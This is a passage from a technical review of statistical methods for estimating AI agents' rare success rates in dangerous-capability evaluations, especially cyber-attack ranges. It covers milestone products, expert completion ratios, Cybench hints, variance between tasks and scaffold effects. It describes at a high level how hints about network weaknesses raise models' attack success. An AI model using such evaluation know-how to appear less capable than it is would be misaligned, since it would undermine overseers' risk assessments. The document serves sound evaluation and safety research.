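Højmark and colleagues tried expert best-of-N on the ten tasks they had used to test milestones, with three guided runs per task and 16 continuations per step. On the freon task, the method estimated a success rate of 0.2%, while the actual rate was 58% under strict grading and 91% under outcome grading. The 91% figure is the fairer comparison because the guided runs also had only to reach the right final answer.

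The estimates barely tracked difficulty. The agent completed the doubling task 96% of the time and the program-modification task only 3% of the time, but the doubling task got the lower estimate (0.4%, against 0.8%). The doubling task has eight milestones, and taking the first choice at each would give 1/256, or about 0.4%. The estimate was probably so low only because every step counted as one bit of expert help, which halved it.

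The same researchers proposed an alternative, the expert completion ratio. The expert counts how many of the sampled continuations make progress, including duplicates, and then chooses the best one for the agent to carry out. The evaluator uses the fraction that make progress as the pass rate for each step and multiplies these rates together. If 10, 3 and 5 of 10 continuations make progress at three steps, the estimate is 1 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. A trivial step now barely lowers the estimate, provided the prior is weak. With a uniform prior, a step where all ten continuations make progress would count as 11/12, and eight such steps would reduce the estimate to 50%. The researchers used a much weaker prior, which gives 98% for the same eight steps.

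The table compares both methods with the share of unaided runs that reached the right final answer, in percent.

| Task | Unaided runs | Expert best-of-N | Expert completion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program modification | 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Marathon pace | 25 | 0.0 | 8 |
| Fibonacci square | 29 | 1.7 | 37 |
| Debugging | 40 | 5.0 | 30 |
| Secret Santa | 48 | 1.7 | 36 |
| Collatz sequence | 76 | 14 | 65 |
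| Scavenger hunt | 79 | 0.4 | 37 |
| Freon volume | 91 | 0.2 | 24 |
| Food sales | 95 | 5.5 | 70 |
| Repeated doubling | 96 | 0.4 | 98 |
| Average | 58 | 3 | 41 |

The completion ratio is clearly better than expert best-of-N, but it underestimated the unaided rate on eight of the ten tasks. Its average error was 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for the milestone method. However, these tasks were chosen to suit milestones, and the completion ratio can be used where no milestones exist.

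The estimate also depends on two doubtful assumptions. One is that a continuation the expert rejects would never lead to success. Agents often recover from mistakes, so this makes the estimate too low. If 3 of 10 continuations make progress at each of three steps, the estimate is 2.7%. If the agent would recover from half of the other continuations, its real chance is 65% per step, or 27% overall.

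The other assumption is that all the continuations counted as progress are equally good starting points for the next step. The expert continues from the best one, so the estimate can be too high. Suppose 5 of 10 continuations make progress at the first step, and 1 of 10 continuations from the best of those five makes progress at the second. The estimate is 5%. If the other four could not have led to progress at the second step, the true rate is 1%.

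The sizes of both errors are unknown on tasks where success is rare, which are the tasks that matter here, and the researchers wanted tests on harder tasks. The expert's workload also grows quickly. A single run with 20 steps and 16 continuations per step gives the expert 320 messages to judge, and another expert might judge them differently.

### Subtask questions in Cybench

A written hint requires much less of an expert's time, because the evaluator can write it once and give it to every agent. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses written hints for 40 professional-level hacking exercises taken from competitions. In its guided mode, an agent gets a series of questions, such as which file contains the login details, and the last question always asks for the flag. The agent gets one attempt at each question and moves on even if its answer is wrong.

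Zhang and colleagues report three scores: whether the agent finds the flag without the questions, whether it finds the flag with them, and the share of questions it answers correctly. The first two have the same goal, so the difference between them should measure what the questions contribute. That difference was small and inconsistent. With one attempt per exercise, guidance helped four of eight models, hurt three and made no difference to one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven exercises without guidance and six with it, while GPT-4o went from five to seven. Differences of one or two exercises could easily be due to chance. The budgets also differed, since an unguided attempt had 15 steps and a guided one had five per question.

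Guidance made some harder exercises solvable. Without it, no model solved an exercise that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. With guidance, an interactive terminal and the best of three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one that had taken two hours. On the hardest exercise, which took humans almost 25 hours, the questions pointed to the right technique, but no model could carry it out.

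Later questions can also reveal the answers to earlier ones. In one exercise, the second question asks which file contains a certain flaw, and the third question names the file. GPT-4o got the second question wrong and the other four right, including the flag. It therefore scored 80% on the questions and was credited with fully solving the exercise, although it had failed to find the flaw by itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that adding subtasks changes the task. Some later work, such as *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), uses a version of the benchmark that omits the subtasks and scores only the flag.

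### Using hints to locate the obstacle

Later evaluations have used increasing amounts of help to find out where agents fail. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, from April 2025, describes tests on two simulated networks, each with three versions. The model got only the goal in the first version, a rough plan as well in the second, and part of the code needed for the attack in the third. No model succeeded on either network in the first two versions, but o3 and o4-mini succeeded at a high rate in the third.

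The milestones reached on the larger network, which imitates an online shop, show what each kind of help contributed. With only the goal, the models did not get far. With a plan that listed the relevant components and their rough order, o3 and o4-mini advanced until they had to run their own code on the web server. The partial code got them past that point. The models therefore had trouble both finding the route and carrying out its hardest step. OpenAI concluded that the models did not pose a high risk of autonomous cyber operations. However, after thirty failures in each version, the success rate could still be as high as 12%. Some older models also did not always read the code properly, so failure with help can mean that the agent ignored the help.

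*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes the levels of help more systematic. In its web tasks, an agent first gets only the address of an application, then also the pages that contain weaknesses, and finally the type of each weakness. In its network tasks, the agent gets an entry point, then a map of the network, then the specific weaknesses. More concrete hints raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 16.1% to 33.0% on the web tasks and from 31.7% to 46.3% on the network tasks. On the web tasks, naming the pages alone raised some success rates by up to 22 percentage points, which suggests that agents often fail because they never find the right page. But GPT-5.5 still failed on two thirds of the web weaknesses with the more concrete hints, so searching is not its only difficulty.

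Such a pair of rates can be read as a two-milestone product. If the hint supplies exactly what the agent would otherwise have to find, then

unaided rate = P(finds it alone) × hinted rate.

On the web tasks, GPT-5.5's implied chance of finding the information alone is 16.1/33.0, or 49%. This is a rough average over many weaknesses, and it assumes that the hint only supplies the information and doesn't also save steps or show the agent that a solution exists. When the unaided rate is zero, the implied chance is also zero, so the evaluator still has the original problem.

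A hint may also correct a misjudgement instead of filling a gap in skill. In *Memphis* (2026), an agent in a simulated lamp-making project averaged 1.0 lamps per trial without a hint and 9.2 with one. The hint explained where to buy parts, who could wire them, and that phone stands worked well. Without it, the agent had rejected a suitable stand because it compared the stand's price with the price of an electrical part instead of the budget. One better comparison might have produced much of the gain, so the size of an improvement is a poor guide to how much an agent still has to learn.

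Partial scores can also rise with help while the final answer stays wrong. In a workplace task in *The Agent's First Day* (2026), an agent scored 0.31 on its checkpoints without help and 0.62 when it received the correct data. With a hint about the right algorithm, it scored 0.85, but it applied the algorithm to its own faulty data and got the wrong answer.

An evaluator can limit how much a hint gives away by giving it only when the agent is stuck. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of adventure games, divides each game's solution into hints that match its milestones. In one game, the software gave a hint only after 100 steps without progress. The number of hints then measures help, and easy parts of the task don't add to it. Like bits, the hint count has no fixed relation to a success rate, but if the task and hints stay the same, it can show that a new model gets stuck less often than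 an old one.

Success with help also matters directly if the danger is a skilled person working with the model, because that person can supply a plan, reject bad suggestions or write the hardest piece of code. For an attacker who already has that code, the high success rates OpenAI measured with partial code provided are more relevant than the zero rates it measured without it.

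## Variation between tasks and the design of a fixed budget

The estimates so far concern an agent's success rate on one task. A developer usually wants to make a broader claim, for example that a model cannot attack small company networks in general. Milestones reduce only the error that comes from chance variation between runs of the same task, and a broader claim has other sources of error. The evaluator may have picked tasks that suit the agent unusually well or badly. The prompt, scaffold, model version and token budget also affect the result, and another evaluator could reasonably have chosen differently.

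### Chance within tasks and differences between them

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate chance within tasks from differences between them. They assume that the evaluator draws T tasks at random from a larger population and runs the agent m times on each. Every task has its own true success rate p, and the between-task variance is the variance of these rates across the population. The within-task variance is the variance of a single pass-or-fail run, p(1 − p), averaged over the tasks. If the evaluator averages the T measured pass rates, the variance of the result is

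between-task variance/T + within-task variance/(Tm).

Extra runs make the rate on each tested task more certain but add no tasks, so m appears only in the second term.

For example, an agent might succeed 80% of the time on half of the tasks in the population and 20% of the time on the other half. The standard deviation is then 0.3 between tasks and 0.4 within a task. With two tasks and ten runs on each, the variance is 0.09/2 + 0.16/20, or 0.053, and the standard error is 0.23. If milestones cut the within-task variance tenfold, the standard error falls only to 0.21. Half the time, both tasks come from the same half of the population, and even a perfect measurement then gives 80% or 20% instead of the true average of 50%. Spreading the same 20 runs over 20 tasks would give a standard error of 0.11, even without milestones.

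The between-task term matters only if the claim extends beyond the tested tasks. For the average success rate on these two tasks alone, the standard error is 0.09, and milestones reduce it to 0.03. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent could carry out one specific attack can therefore ignore the term. Milletarì and Kundu caution that the random drawing of tasks is an assumption, and that more runs cannot correct an unrepresentative selection. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually select tasks deliberately, so the formula gives them a rough estimate of the missing uncertainty.

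Differences between tasks can account for most of the variance in an estimate even when success is rare. Suppose the agent's success rate is 0.1% on nine tasks in ten and 7.1% on the tenth, for an average of 0.8%. With two randomly chosen tasks and 100 runs on each, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. Removing all within-task variance would reduce it only to 1.5 points, nearly twice the average rate. In 81% of evaluations, both tasks would be of the harder kind, and a precise milestone estimate would be close to 0.1%.

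Milletarì and Kundu leave the division of a budget to future work, but their formula gives a simple answer. If preparing a task costs as much as C runs, the best number of runs per task is

m = √(C × within-task variance/between-task variance).

With the variances from the 80%-and-20% example and a task that costs as much as 100 runs, the optimal number of runs per task, m, is about 13. A tenfold cut in within-task variance lowers m to about four, so the evaluator should spend most of the savings on more tasks. Milestones also make each task more expensive to prepare, which raises m again.

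An evaluator who does not know the within-task variance can measure it on some of the tasks. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which the evaluator runs 880 coding tasks once and a random 220 of them a second time. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) shifts runs towards the tasks with the noisiest outcomes. This makes the average more precise but suits safety tests badly. The standard rule makes the number of runs proportional to √[p(1 − p)], where p is the task's success rate. A task with a 50% success rate therefore gets about five times as many runs as one with a 1% rate, although the 1% task may be the one that matters.

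### Repeated runs and milestones are not new tasks

Treating every run as if it came from a new task is a common mistake that makes the standard error too small. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks, with success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and 20 runs on each. The correct standard error was 0.073, but a formula that treated the 400 runs as independent gave 0.025. With 100 runs per task, that formula would give about 0.011, but the correct standard error would still be about 0.065 because there are only 20 tasks.

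The size of this mistake depends on the correlation between runs of the same task, which is the between-task share of the total variance. With m runs per task, ignoring the correlation makes the calculated variance too small by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × correlation. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark for office agents, had a correlation of 0.48 in a pilot. With ten runs per task, ignoring that correlation would make the calculated variance 5.3 times too small.

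Tasks that share an environment are not always correlated. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), 84 game-programming tasks share 11 game worlds, and the correlation between tasks in the same world was essentially zero. Grouping the tasks by world raised the standard errors by only 6% on average.

Milestones within one run are dependent, because in an ordered chain an agent cannot reach the tenth without completing the first nine. Ten runs on a 32-step range produce 320 step results. If an agent passes each step 95% of the time and stops at its first failure, the standard error of the average number of steps completed is 3.6 steps, but treating the 320 results as independent gives only 0.9.

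Positive correlation between equally hard stages would raise the end-to-end pass rate above the product of the stage pass rates, as with the hidden common cause described earlier. Khanal and colleagues, however, cite a rate below the product as evidence that errors within a run are also correlated. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of short tasks, which would imply about 33% on tasks four times as long if stages were independent, but it passed only 22.2%. This shortfall does not support their argument, and more likely means that the long tasks had harder stages or that earlier work made later stages harder.

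To get an interval that allows for these dependencies, an evaluator can resample tasks and runs in turn:

1. Draw T tasks from the T tested ones, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each task drawn, draw m of its runs with replacement, keeping all the milestones of a run together.
3. Recalculate the estimate from these runs.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.

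For the milestone method, the evaluator in step 2 draws separately from the runs that started at each milestone. If those runs began from the agent's own saved states, the evaluator should first draw the saved states and then draw from the runs that started at each one.

Resampling works poorly with very few tasks. With two tasks, half of the resamples contain the same task twice. In the 80%-and-20% example, the variance calculated this way averages 0.034, but the true value is 0.053.

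### Six long tasks

AISI's published cyber time horizons have this weakness. AISI calculates their uncertainty by resampling tasks and runs 1,000 times, but its estimates of longer horizons depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for any of the six. It acknowledges that a bigger sample could include long tasks that are easier or harder for models.

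Mythos Preview solved all six tasks every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time after AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens. For recent models, AISI typically averages five runs per task on its hacking exercises. Five runs per task would give 30 successes, but from only six tasks. If the six were a random sample of long tasks, the one-sided 97.5% lower confidence limit on the share of such tasks that Mythos Preview can solve would be about 54%. More runs or milestones on the same six tasks would not raise this lower limit.

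Resampling six solved tasks also yields only solved tasks, so the data do not show at what task length the model would start to fail. For this reason, AISI reports large upper error bars for both models. It leaves its cyber ranges out of the time-horizon estimates because there are only two.

AISI also recalculated its earlier doubling time of 4.7 months with each model left out in turn, and the results ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. This suggests that the trend doesn't depend heavily on any one model, but it doesn't test the choice of tasks, because every estimate used the same ones.

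### Scaffolds, prompts, versions and token limits

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how much the scaffold matters in 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. Their reliability coefficient is the share of score variance that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. It was between 0.94 and 0.99 when they ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 when they ranked the underlying models, because some models do better with one scaffold and others with another.

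More tasks cannot remove that uncertainty. With n scaffolds and unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models is at most

model variance/(model variance + model–scaffold variance/n).

If the two variances are equal and the evaluator uses two scaffolds, the limit is 0.67. On the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied, even infinitely many tasks would improve reliability by at most about 0.10. These results concern rankings. The problem is worse for absolute success rates, because a scaffold that holds every model back equally leaves the ranking unchanged but makes every model look safer than it is.

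In a small test reported in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o solved 10 of 15 customer-service tasks with one scaffold and 6 with another. Each task was run only once, so chance alone could easily produce such a gap. However, the same scaffold was the worst for all three models tested, which makes chance a less convincing explanation.

Rerunning an unchanged setup helps an evaluator judge such gaps. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), a rerun three days later gave the same average success rate, but the 95% interval for the change extended about seven points in either direction. Comparing configurations on the same tasks is also important. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns that pooling raw scores from several tasks makes differences between tasks look like differences between configurations.

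Varying the prompt can be more informative than repeating it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. With the same number of calls, asking each question three times in the same words gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as dividing the calls among questions, prompts and repeats according to where the variance lay. Agents' results vary more between runs than multiple-choice answers do, so repeats are more useful for agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint exercise by government institutes whose cyber tests included an analysis of prompt variations.

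The average success rate over configurations may be the wrong target for a safety claim, because an attacker can choose the best configuration. An evaluator can use pilot runs to find the best scaffold and prompt, then measure the success rate in new runs, because luck usually inflates the winner's pilot score. AISI instead deliberately uses a simple scaffold and a low token limit in its time-horizon tests, which keeps models comparable but understates what they can do. Its results for two checkpoints of Mythos Preview suggest that a finding may not hold even for another version of the same model.

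### A design for one budget

Peng and colleagues propose an eight-step protocol for comparing separately tested stages with full runs. An evaluator with a fixed budget can follow most of it and add two steps: dividing the budget between full runs and restarts, and testing an easier variant of the task.

Take the task with three milestones and a 20% pass rate at each, and a budget equal to 400 full runs. At the $168 per run used earlier, this would cost about $67,000. If each restart costs a third of a full run, the evaluator could divide the budget like this:

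| Part of the test | Runs | Cost in full runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full runs of the real task | 100 | 100 |
| Restarts on the real task | 150 at each milestone | 150 |
| Full runs of an easier variant | 50 | 50 |
| Restarts on the easier variant | 50 at each milestone | 50 |
| The same under a second division | 50 at each milestone | 50 |

Before the first run, the evaluator writes down the milestones and their tests, the prepared states, the budgets, and what to do if the agent never passes one of the milestones. The protocol also requires calculating the product before measuring the full-run success rate, so that the measured rate cannot influence the calculation. Each restart gets a third of the tokens allowed in a full run, and the evaluator reports the tokens, tool calls, time and retries used in both restarts and full runs.

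The restarts on the real task give a relative standard error of 29%. Using the whole budget for restarts would reduce the error to 17%, and using it all for full runs would give 56%. The checks reduce precision somewhat, but the estimate is still about twice as precise as one from full runs alone. The 100 full runs are mainly meant to catch solutions that the milestones leave out.

The easier variant makes full successes common enough to check whether multiplying the milestone pass rates gives the right success rate. Peng and colleagues recommend keeping the predicted success rate away from zero where possible, though they do not suggest this method. The variant should keep the task's structure but make each stage easier, for instance with weaker passwords. If the agent then passes each milestone 60% of the time, the product is 22%, and 50 full runs would contain about 11 successes. Comparing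 the product with the observed success rate can reveal a product that is wrong by a factor of about two. A hint that spells out the route would be a poor way to make the task easier, since it would also discourage the agent from leaving that route.

Agreement on the easier variant does not prove that the product is right on the real task. Other routes that add 1.2 percentage points would be too small to detect on the easier variant, where the success rate is 22% with a standard error of six points. On the real task, they would more than double the success rate.

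The second division of the task is better used on the easier variant because it needs less data there. With fifty restarts at each of its milestones, the evaluator can detect a difference of about a factor of 1.7 between the two products. If the evaluator split the 450 restarts on the real task between two divisions, they could detect only a difference of about a factor of three or more.

Finally, the evaluator reports raw counts. If the agent passes 30, 28 and 33 of 150 runs at the three milestones, the product of the pass rates is 0.82%, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.47% to 1.4%. With the counts, readers can recalculate the interval and see whether one milestone contributes most of the uncertainty. The interval covers only chance variation on this task, for this version of the model, scaffold and budget. To support a claim about network attacks in general, it would be better to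 make restarts on several tasks and run the full set of checks on only one or two.

Peng and colleagues ran no experiments. They say that every component of their protocol exists in some published evaluation, but that none of the studies they reviewed combines them all. ChainSWE and SWE-Milestone, for example, did not multiply their separate pass rates to make a prediction. None of the nine studies in their comparison checked whether its conclusions would hold if the task were divided differently. Højmark and colleagues did multiply the rates and compared the result with full runs on their ten short tasks, but they divided each task in only one way.

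Peng and colleagues suggest first trying the protocol on an existing coding benchmark and reusing its published stages. They also name results that would count against the proposal, such as compatible prepared states requiring too many resources to build. That could be a serious problem on a cyber range, where each restart may involve restoring about 20 machines.
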